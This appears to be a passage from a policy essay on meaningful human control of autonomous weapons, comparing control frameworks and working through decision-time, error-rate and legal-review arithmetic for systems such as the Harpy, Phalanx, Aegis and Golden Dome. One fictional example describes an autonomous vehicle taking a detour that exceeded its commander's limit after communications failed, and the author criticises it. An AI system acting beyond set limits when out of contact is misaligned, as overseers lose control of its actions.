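In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognize a strong reason to go out, but be unable to do so because their mechanism doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon and the people around it as one mechanism of this kind, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

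**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. A good record isn't enough, because the condition also covers how the system would behave in different circumstances. For example, a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A targeting system that tracks the presence of children would report children when they were there and not otherwise. It would also change what it does if their presence gave its users a reason to hold back.

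**Tracing** requires that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of the crash, but we can trace the crash back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. For a weapon, the person we trace the outcome to must have understood what the weapon could do. If the operator had no fair chance to understand this, responsibility may lie with the designers.

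Applying tracking to the Harpy means asking whether anything would have gone differently if a school had stood next to the antenna. The weapon would have dived anyway, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. In the checked launch, the officer would have held off if the aircraft had seen a school, so the system as a whole tracks this reason not to attack for as long as the aircraft's report remains accurate. In the blind launch, no person or machine would have responded to the school, so tracking fails.

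Both launches satisfy tracing, because the officer understood the weapon and chose to send it. This makes tracing a weak test by itself, since a massacre that can easily be traced to a reckless officer would also pass.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and the system may even be under meaningful control while it pursues bad goals. So two people can accept the condition and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it. The question about the school is still one of the most useful to ask, because someone who can describe what the officer or the weapon would have done differently has identified where the control is.

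### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini gave up on finding one level of control that suits every weapon. They began with three jobs that the human must always do: catch mistakes that would harm civilians, be someone a court can hold responsible, and make sure that a moral agent takes the decisions about people's lives. They then adapted a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

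1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks according to goals set at the start, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on rules for exceptions, based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that planners have already chosen, or in deserts and on high seas without civilians. Level 4 might be acceptable for defenses that only shoot at objects, such as a Phalanx firing at missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered level 5 incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time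 were tight enough that the choice of targets could be reliably traced to a person.

They would count firing a salvo of missiles at one particular line of enemy tanks as human selection, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They were more doubtful about the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. It can't loiter, so nobody would fire it without believing there were targets in the box, but the missile still selects the final target. They called this a borderline case and leaned against making an exception for it. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided version that let a person pick the target, because the original mode didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

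The blind launch clearly fails. The checked launch probably fails too, because the Harpy, unlike the Brimstone, can loiter, which Amoroso and Tamburrini treat as a reason for more human control.

This is the strictest of the five accounts, and it puts the burden of argument on whoever wants less control. That seems sensible when a mistake could kill many people, but it means that a country with a good case for an exception has to persuade other governments, including its rivals. The levels also have the same defect as "in the loop" and "on the loop", because a person at level 2 can choose from the list without thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore added design and training requirements that operators get information they can understand, including why the machine proposes a target, and learn where the machine is likely to go wrong.

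### Control spread across planning

All four accounts so far look for a person who decides. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that nobody knew what meaningful human control meant in practice, and looked at how armed forces choose their targets. On this view, control is spread across the whole targeting process. A pilot who bombs a planned target may know very little about it, because commanders, lawyers and staff have already selected and reviewed it. A test based only on what the pilot knows would therefore miss most of the control.

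Just Security's 2025 essay *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this argument back to the designers. Developers choose the training data and the interface, commanders limit the area, targets and time, and operators guide and observe the system and end its engagements. The essay argues that operators have the least control in some ways, because they get tired, get too much information and may face a machine faster than they are. A commander's limits can do more good than an operator's last-minute intervention.

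This is a convincing description of armed forces and a useful corrective to policies that rely entirely on one person with a stop button. But a long chain of judgments may still include none about the attack itself. A developer can't weigh the harm to a village she has never heard of. Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar objection to the Dutch government's view that commanders could exercise meaningful control while planning. Planning may be enough for a target known in advance, such as a bridge, but it helps much less with targets that turn up later.

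Just Security's essay partly meets this objection with its call for states to specify who exercises judgment, when and where. In the checked launch, we could write down who suspected the radar, who looked for civilians and who decided to launch. In the blind launch, the developers supplied a target profile and the officer a stretch of coast, but nobody considered who lived near the radars. Spread-out control therefore gives the same result as Article 36's elements, provided someone checks the list for missing judgments.

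| Account | Checked launch | Blind launch |
|---|---|---|
| Four elements | Probably passes | Fails on information about the context |
| Three components | Passes | Fails on sufficient information, with rare exceptions |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes while the aircraft's report remains accurate | Passes tracing, fails tracking |
| Strict levels by default | Probably fails | Fails |
| Control across planning | Passes if planners looked at both the radar and the people nearby | Fails, because nobody considered the people nearby |

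The accounts agree about the blind launch, even though they come from campaigners, defense analysts, philosophers and lawyers. They disagree about the checked launch because only Amoroso and Tamburrini normally require a person to select or approve each target.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armed forces should stop talking about control. They define meaningful human control as direct supervision of a system by an operator who can intervene. An enemy can jam the communications link this requires, and constant supervision removes much of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

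They would rather copy mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. S. Kate Devitt proposed an earlier version in 2023, in which commanders would set out in advance which actions a system may take in a range of situations. Her proposal was inspired by the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3%, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, then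 takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves. They present this as the sort of initiative we would expect from a human subordinate.

Waiting might have killed the soldier, so it is hard to object in this case. But the limit stopped applying when the link failed, which is when the commander most needed it. Suppose a Harpy finds no radar on the headland, loses contact, and searches the next valley, which nobody has checked, because its commander's broader purpose was to suppress the enemy's air defenses. A weapon that can't reach its commander can usually break off its search without the delay killing anyone, so its limits should stay fixed when communications fail.

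Mission command also depends on subordinates who can answer for what they do. A lieutenant who exceeds orders may face a court-martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust between commander and subordinate doesn't extend to machines, but argue that the people who chose to deploy the machine always remain in a chain of responsibility. That may satisfy the tracing condition, but it doesn't show that the machine will respond to the right reasons once it is operating on its own.

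The disagreement is partly about words. Neither Article 36 nor Horowitz and Scharre require continuous oversight, so the complaint about jamming doesn't count against their accounts. If a commander sets limits that the machine can't relax, "command" is another name for a bounded run, which most accounts of control allow.

### Adding up a score

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, turn meaningful human control into a number. They wrote the formula for cyber weapons that states use, but its five dimensions would make sense for other weapons. Each gets a score from 0 to 1:

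- **Understanding:** how fully people have described the system's behavior before using it.
- **Prediction:** whether they can list its targets in advance.
- **Override:** whether a designated operator can abort at any time.
- **Time:** how long passes between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible.
- **Audit:** whether a body outside the unit can review a log of each action.

The formula is a plain weighted sum, with weights that the paper calls illustrative:

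Control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

A system that scores 0 for time and 1 for everything else therefore gets 0.90. This could happen if the operator had a stop button that always worked, but each action was already irreversible when it appeared on the screen, so the button could only prevent the next one.

Whether 0.90 is good enough depends on the target. The pass mark is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The paper sets R at 15 but notes that no court has adopted that figure. The system that leaves no time to intervene passes if π is 0.85, which puts the pass mark at 0.875, but fails if the targets are wholly civilian (π = 1), which raises it to 0.98.

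The Harpy's result is stranger still, because it can pass even in the blind launch. If nobody can recall it and it dives as soon as it finds a match, it scores 0 for override and roughly 0 for time. Suppose it gets 1 for understanding, 0.5 for prediction, and 0 for audit because its records are destroyed with it. The total is 0.375. A radar that matches a military signal is probably military, so π might be only 0.05, which lowers the pass mark to 0.315. The Harpy passes because π describes the target and leaves out the people who live beside it.

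In Nayak and colleagues' total, high scores can make up for a low one. Their statement that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total" is true in the sense that lowering one score never raises the sum. But in an example from their footnote, a system with 0.60 for override and 1 for everything else gets 0.88, which is above 0.875, although their minimum for override is about 0.93. They therefore require a separate check of each dimension alongside the total. With that check, both the system that leaves no time and the Harpy fail.

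But checking the five minimums separately makes the sum unnecessary for deciding which systems pass. The pass mark is the weighted sum of those minimums, so any system that meets all five will reach it. The total could still be useful for ranking systems, if people agreed on the weights.

The paper's main finding holds despite this criticism. The paper scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security firms have attributed to states, and all of them failed, with totals from 0.19 to 0.66. Each operation also fell short on all five dimensions separately, so the result doesn't depend on adding them up. The only system that passed was a hypothetical one for network defense, which scored 0.91. When three separate instances of a language model applied the same criteria, they scored that system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark.

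### Which conditions can replace each other

A test of meaningful control shouldn't let strength in one area make up for a missing condition in another. A perfect log helps investigators find out who was at fault, and may make the next commander more careful, but it can't help people the weapon has already killed. An officer who knows everything about the Harpy's seeker but nothing about the coast can't weigh the harm to civilians. Most of the accounts require every condition to be met. Horowitz and Scharre call all three of their components essential, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both of their conditions necessary, and Article 36 wants a sufficient amount of control in each area.

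The power to intervene is the main exception. It is meant to keep a weapon from acting on an outdated judgment, and a short enough run can do the same. So Horowitz and Scharre are right that nobody needs to call back a thrown rock, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had good reason to want a way to abort a long search. This also fits Article 36's suggestion that intervention may be necessary for weapons that operate for longer.

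A reasonable test therefore has three conditions, and a weapon's users have to meet all of them:

1. An identifiable person decides to start the run and answers for it.
2. That person knows, from testing and training, what the weapon will treat as a target and how it behaves, and knows enough about the place to judge who might be harmed.
3. The weapon stops, by itself or because somebody stops it, before that knowledge goes out of date.

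The checked launch passes the test. If the officer wanted to keep the Harpy over the headland for two hours instead of twenty minutes, someone would have to keep watching the headland and be able to call the weapon off.

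## Working out how much time the cycle leaves a person

A person can approve a shot or call one off only if the decision cycle leaves enough time. Anyone who knows a few figures about the weapon and its targets can estimate that time with simple arithmetic. If it is close to zero, even a well-trained person can't make the decision in time.

### Time to approve a shot

For a defensive weapon, the calculation is:

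Time available = (distance at detection ÷ closing speed) − tracking time − time needed to intercept

The closing speed is how fast the gap between the target and the defender shrinks. During the tracking time, the program confirms that the object is real and calculates where it is going. The time needed to intercept covers the last part of the target's flight, when it is too late to start shooting.

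A ship's radar can't detect objects far past the horizon, so an attacking missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden until it is fairly close. The detection distance in kilometers is roughly 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in meters. For an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, this gives about 27.6 km. This example assumes that tracking takes 10 seconds and that the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 km away.

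| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 27.6 km | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Minus tracking | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Minus the last 5 km | 17 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Time left to decide | 65 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time per missile if four arrive together | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

The 5 km limit suits a crew that wants to try a short-range missile first and keep the ship's gun in reserve. A crew that relies on the Phalanx alone has a later deadline but gets the gun's recommendation later. The gun's tracking radar takes over at around 8 km, and the gun opens fire at around 2 km. A missile covers the distance between those points in 20 seconds at 300 m/s and less than 7 seconds at 900 m/s. In January 2024 the US destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within a mile, a distance a missile flying at 300 m/s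 covers in a little over five seconds.

These figures only matter in comparison with the time a person needs to notice the alert, understand what the object is, decide, and act. If a crew takes 20 seconds to do this in drills, then under the table's assumptions it has time to decide about a single missile flying at up to about 750 m/s. If four missiles arrive together and one officer has to consider each separately, the officer needs 80 seconds, which is more than the time available even at 300 m/s.

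Dividing by four is a slight simplification, because an officer could approve all four targets as a group. That seems reasonable if they came over the horizon together at the same speed, but it is dangerous if one of them might be a friendly aircraft. More officers at more consoles would also help, provided they divide the targets among themselves.

Drills probably make crews look faster than they are, because a crew in a drill is expecting an attack. In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the US frigate *Stark*, whose crew was not expecting an attack. The ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby, both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

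The detection distance can also be much shorter than the horizon allows. Christi Montgomery, a US Navy commander, notes in *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a Naval War College paper, that turbulent air and cluttered coastlines can make a radar miss real objects or report ones that don't exist. If the radar in the example first detects the missile at half the distance, 19 seconds remain at 300 m/s and none at 900 m/s. So the calculation should use the detection distance in bad conditions as well as the advertised one.

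Some failures to decide have little to do with speed. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) recounts how drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but couldn't establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, after arriving at the same time as a returning friendly drone. Nobody fired an interceptor. Extra seconds would not have helped at Langley, and might have helped at Tower 22 only if someone had used them to tell the two drones apart.

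### Time to stop

A person who supervises a weapon that is already firing has a different problem. The stopping delay is the time between something going wrong and a stop order taking effect, and the calculation is:

Further cycles completed = stopping delay ÷ cycle time

If the stopping delay is 60 seconds and each cycle takes 10 seconds, the weapon completes six more cycles before it stops. If each cycle ends in a shot, the weapon fires six more shots after the first mistake.

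Most of the delay is likely to come from the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor takes 40 seconds to notice the problem and 15 to decide that it is serious, and the order takes 5 seconds to reach the weapon. A stop button that worked instantly would save only 5 seconds, or half a cycle. A display that let the supervisor notice the problem in 10 seconds would save 30 seconds, or three cycles. Testers who report only how quickly a weapon responds to the button are therefore measuring the smallest part of the delay.

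We can also use the calculation to find the longest acceptable delay. If a commander can accept no more than two further passes, the total delay must be 20 seconds or less. If no crew can manage that, the commander needs a different limit, such as the amount of ammunition. With a 60-second stopping delay, a Phalanx firing continuously would empty its magazine in 20 seconds, long before anyone stopped it.

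Neither calculation deals with small errors that add up over a long run without any one of them looking like a reason to stop.

### What the crew decides in each mode

Defensive systems let the crew choose where in the cycle a person acts. In manual mode, one of the Phalanx's two main modes, the program finds a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the other, the program runs the whole cycle, so the crew makes its decisions earlier. They choose when to switch the mode on and can adjust the range of speeds at which an approaching object counts as a threat.

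Other ship defenses offer a similar choice. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a US Navy training text, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, a program that combines readings from several sensors. The program either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and releases decoys itself.

Aegis is a much larger system that controls a warship's radar and missiles. It can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Before a deployment, the crew finds out what threats are likely in the area and writes "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about the objects the radar picks up. A rule can use an object's position, course, speed and identity, whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself as friendly, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. The crew should update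 the rules when the ship moves to another region. If an object matches the rules for a threat, Aegis can select and launch a weapon without further human action.

As Montgomery describes it, though, the US Navy doesn't normally let Aegis do this. The doctrine statements include a pause before firing, and the Navy also uses a physical switch with a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, that disables the missile launchers. People monitor the whole process and decide whether to fire.

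Operators told Montgomery they did this because they thought the decision to use lethal force belongs to the ship's commanding officer, and because they didn't trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself. They distrusted it partly because radar makes mistakes and partly because they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. The second problem is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace approval with rules written in advance, because the crew may have written every rule and still not know what the rules will do together.

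Montgomery thinks pausing for permission is becoming too dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea by missiles flying at three times the speed of sound. The ship's Aegis system is set to wait for permission, and by the time the battle stations alarm sounds, the missiles are less than five seconds away. The timing is plausible. Under the table's assumptions, a missile flying at 1,000 m/s would leave about 13 seconds to decide.

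Her paper also contains the best argument for the pause. The *Nitze* is on a peacetime mission close to a Chinese outpost, and she warns that an accidental shot there could look like an American attack. The Navy is therefore accepting some risk to the ship to lower the risk of starting a war. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a surprise attack is and how often Aegis would fire at something harmless. Montgomery notes that the radar's error rate is classified.

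Automatic mode has caused damage even in combat. In February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the cloud and hit the *Missouri* with four rounds, though nobody was hurt.

### When approval becomes a veto

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defense systems that at least 60 countries have used, traces the loss of human control to faster aircraft and missiles. It roughly measures the remaining control by how quickly a system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once. These two measures correspond closely to the speed and the number of missiles in the calculation above.

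According to the study, when a system operates at machine speed, a requirement for human approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. In principle, if the operator does nothing, a program that needs approval does not fire, while one subject only to a veto fires. But an operator who has four seconds and knows that the ship may be lost if nobody fires can do little more than go along with the program or object.

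The British government's description of its own practice blurs this distinction. In November 2014, Lord Astor of Hever told Parliament in a written answer that a human authorizes every weapon release in British operations, including by the Phalanx. But the Ministry of Defence has described the Phalanx as able to destroy incoming rockets automatically "within very limited parameters". The two statements are consistent if British crews never use automatic mode, or if switching it on counts as authorizing whatever the gun then fires at. Judging British control of the gun requires knowing which explanation is correct.

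The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave three reasons why the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful control: they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. *Meaning-less Human Control* disputes this, arguing that operators often lack the awareness and understanding of the program they need to override it usefully. The calculation supports the paper on this point, since an override that arrives too late can't prevent the first mistaken shot. The campaign's other two reasons hold up better because they don't depend on anyone reacting in time, though the Phalanx can also shoot at crewed aircraft.

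### Golden Dome and faster missile defense

The most ambitious case for automatic fire is now Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States. It would combine defenses on land, at sea and in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that its most contentious part is a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. The fleet doesn't exist yet, but the US Space Force has signed agreements with 12 companies to build prototypes by 2028.

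Officials and former officials cited both the number of missiles and the need for speed as reasons to automate the shield. Slides from an industry event in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", and Defense One (2025) quoted an explanation that AI was necessary because the shield would face far more than the dozen or so missiles that North Korea or Iran might launch. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argued that the timelines require command systems that make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

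The US Army was more cautious. In March 2025 it planned to start by defining what human operators do at each terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). This is sensible because some of those tasks may need no human judgment, and automating them would leave operators more time for the ones that do.

In September 2026 the head of the program, General Michael Guetlein, said that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become increasingly automated if the threat speeds up. Two days later, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

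Under Guetlein's plan, the system would still be waiting for a human to approve each shot when a surprise attack began, because such an attack starts in peacetime. Somebody would have to recognize the attack and change the setting, which would use up some of the time available to respond, and that time is just as short when the attack is unexpected. The *Stark*'s Phalanx was on standby for a similar reason, since nobody expected an attack.

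An orbital interceptor has to hit a missile before the missile's engines burn out, so the burn time replaces the flight time in the calculation. If the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the nearest interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it, a person has 15 seconds to decide. One officer who had to decide on a hundred missiles in that time would have 0.15 seconds for each. A hundred officers could take one missile each, but they couldn't decide independently, because an interceptor used on one missile is unavailable for the others.

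Gopalaswamy and Dant, who work in the industry and want the program to succeed, also conclude that a large attack would leave "no time for a human decision on each shot". But they think Guetlein's description leaves out the most important questions: who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself and which it must not, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. Such an enemy might stage a false alarm to push the shield into automatic mode and hope it makes a mistake.

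They want officials to write the rules in advance and practice using them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can turn a radar detection into a public warning within seconds with no human in the chain. The comparison supports writing rules early, but it supports letting a program fire less strongly. A false siren sends people into shelters needlessly, whereas a mistaken shot from orbit might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, and the country that launched the rocket might take this for an attack.

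The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego raise a more basic objection in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). They argue that there is no prospect of a defense that could stop a major Russian or Chinese missile attack in the foreseeable future. If they are right, an attack with hundreds of missiles is a poor reason to give up human approval, because the shield would fail with or without it. That leaves smaller attacks, such as the 20 missiles that North Korea may soon be able to launch. A person still couldn't approve each interception, but might be able to decide once that an attack is under way and the system may defend against it. Fifteen seconds is very little time even for that, unless the person has already decided what would count as an attack.

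### Ways to give a person time

Slowing the cycle helps a person stop the weapon but not approve a defensive shot. If stopping takes 60 seconds, the weapon makes two more passes with a 30-second cycle, compared with six with a 10-second cycle. But a defensive shot must be approved before the enemy's missile arrives, so if the program takes 5 seconds longer to track the missile, the crew has 5 seconds less to decide. A slower cycle also means the weapon handles fewer targets in the same time, which is a minor drawback when attacking a warehouse.

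A pause for approval, like the one the Navy builds into Aegis, guarantees that the system won't fire until a person acts. Every target has to wait while the person decides, and if the person is slow or absent, the ship goes undefended. The person can also decide wrongly, as the crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, did in 1988 when they approved the shot that brought down an Iranian airliner. A pause makes the most sense where firing by mistake would be worse than firing late.

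Detecting the target earlier is the only one of these methods that gives everyone more time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters has a horizon of about 235 km for the same low-flying missile. If the radar can detect the missile at that distance, and the missile flies at 900 m/s, the crew has about four minutes instead of 15 seconds. Ships can also share radar data. McCloskey describes the Aegis cruiser *Yorktown* sending its radar picture to two other ships, one of them beyond its visual horizon, so that they could fire using its data.

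Earlier detection gives a person more time, but it depends on aircraft that have to stay in the air and data links that an enemy can jam. A longer-range radar also finds more objects, and identifying them uses up some of the time gained. Nobody can track a ballistic missile before its launch, which limits how early anyone can detect it.

The remaining option is to decide before activation, as the Aegis crew does when it writes doctrine statements. This can give people hours or days, enough to consult a lawyer and check flight schedules. But they are deciding about a description of a threat, and they can't account for anything it leaves out. The Phalanx doesn't check whether an aircraft identifies itself as friendly, so the crew has to know who is flying nearby before they let it fire.

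In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. He could have waited, because the target was not a real threat. In an attack by fast missiles, a crew would have to make sure the area was clear before the missiles appeared.

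## Testing the system and setting limits before it is switched on

When nobody can approve each use of force, people can still control an autonomous weapon through what they do before they switch it on. They can check whether it is lawful to use at all, test how often it makes mistakes, and restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC reasons that the law requires humans to assess attacks, and that they can do so only before activation because the weapon then selects its targets without them. So whoever activates the weapon must first be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any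 time during the run.

Nobody could think through every possible strike by a weapon that may attack many kinds of object across a whole province for a week. Limits on targets, area and duration reduce the possible strikes to a number that a commander can realistically consider.

Governments disagree about what counts as one attack, and some assess military advantage over an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that share an aim, such as several loitering munitions that hunt radars as part of one assault on an air-defense network. But it says the whole attack must still be a finite event with defined limits.

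### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires governments that have joined the treaty to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop or acquire the weapon.

A weapon can fail the review because a specific treaty bans it, as with lasers designed to blind people. It can also fail because it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning its users can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain what its program will do, because they would be firing it without knowing what it will hit.

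Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so they can rule it out, but neither their review nor the decision to field the weapon can settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The review also covers only the version they examined. In the ICRC's view, a government has to repeat the review if a software change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Frequent updates make this difficult for drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Russian developers use feedback from the front to adapt successful drones to new roles through software updates and small changes to the airframe. If developers update a targeting program every month and a review takes three months, the review will be out of date before it ends. Lawyers and engineers could agree in advance on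 which changes don't affect target selection, and hold back the others until someone has reviewed them.

The ICRC considers legal reviews essential but insufficient, partly because governments disagree about which limits existing law implies. Another weakness is that each government reviews its own weapons.

### How much testing is enough

Reviewers and commanders both need to know how often the weapon goes wrong. An error rate per cycle can sound much better than it is, because errors accumulate over a run. The calculation is:

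Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of cycles

Suppose a weapon makes one wrong engagement in every 10,000 cycles, and each cycle takes 10 seconds. In eight hours it completes 2,880 cycles, and the chance of at least one wrong engagement is 25%.

| Length of run | Cycles | Chance of at least one wrong engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 120 | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 360 | 3.5% |
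| 8 hours | 2,880 | 25% |
| 24 hours | 8,640 | 58% |

The same thing happens when an army uses many weapons at once. If it launches 1,000 drones with this error rate for 20 minutes each, it should expect about 12 wrong engagements. A commander who looks at one drone at a time will not notice the problem, because the risk from each is only 1.2%.

Testers also have to establish the error rate. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after a number of trials with no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below three divided by that number. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 error-free trials. Running only 10,000 is not enough, because a weapon with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would get through them without a mistake 37% of the time. If the weapon makes one error during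 the tests, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

A simulator can run 30,000 ten-second cycles in three and a half days, or much less if it runs faster than real time. Real drones would need 250 flights of 20 minutes to complete the same number. But the 120 cycles in one flight mostly show the same fields in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 120 independent trials.

Shortening the run is usually an easier way to lower the risk than proving that the weapon is more reliable. Bringing the chance of an error over eight hours down to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 287,000, and it would take around 860,000 error-free trials to support that figure. With the original error rate, a commander could reach the same 1% by switching the weapon off after 17 minutes.

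These figures apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 27,000 of the 30,000 trials were in clear weather and 3,000 were in fog. The tests can then rule out only error rates above one in 1,000 in fog. The chance of a wrong engagement during an hour in fog could be as high as 30%, while a commander who had seen only the overall result would expect at most 3.5%.

War also differs from a test range because the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other deceptions as reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than similar technology in peacetime. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the program will use it repeatedly, even if such objects were rare in the tests. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who study political theory and law, write in Asia Times that data from armed conflicts is hard to obtain and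 almost always insufficient for conditions that change so much.

Another weakness of the calculation is that it treats errors as independent. If a program mistakes a certain tractor for an armored vehicle, it will probably do so every time that tractor appears. Such errors cluster, so at the same average error rate, more runs will have no mistakes than if errors were independent, but a bad run may have many.

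### What each limit protects against

Tests can't remove all uncertainty, because engineers can't foresee how a weapon will behave in every situation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC made this point in a joint report that is the source of much current thinking about limits (SIPRI, 2020). They divided the available controls into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision while it runs. After a workshop worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, they concluded that probably no single combination of controls would suit them all.

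Some of these limits predate computers. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off and nobody decides to fire. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once the people who laid them lost control of them. In 1996, governments agreed on rules for landmines that included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could stay active. A UN draft on autonomous weapons now contains similar limits.

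Limiting the type of target protects against attacks on things that only resemble a target or are no longer military objectives. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A hotel that houses troops is a military objective only while it makes an effective contribution to the fighting and an attack on it offers a definite advantage. A target profile that describes the hotel's shape can't show whether the soldiers have left. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that looks for one type of submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks soldiers have taken over may strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

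In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the UN negotiators had dropped this restriction from their draft. The restriction is one of the most useful limits because it keeps the commander's judgment valid for longer, since a tank will almost certainly still be a tank in an hour. But it doesn't protect people who live next to the target, as the Harpy's blind launch along an inhabited coast illustrated.

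**Area.** A geographical limit keeps the weapon out of places that nobody has checked. A drone allowed to search anywhere within 40 kilometers of its launch point could cover about 5,000 square kilometers, while a box two kilometers on each side limits it to four. Users can also mark schools and hospitals inside the box as places the weapon must not strike. An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. If the enemy jams or falsifies satellite navigation, a drone may leave the box while its software still places it inside, so testers should check navigation as carefully as target recognition.

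A time limit reduces the risk that conditions on the ground will change or errors will accumulate while a weapon is operating. The longer it runs, the more likely civilians are to enter the area or soldiers to surrender. The 2020 report therefore recommended tighter limits on targets and area for weapons that have to operate for a long time.

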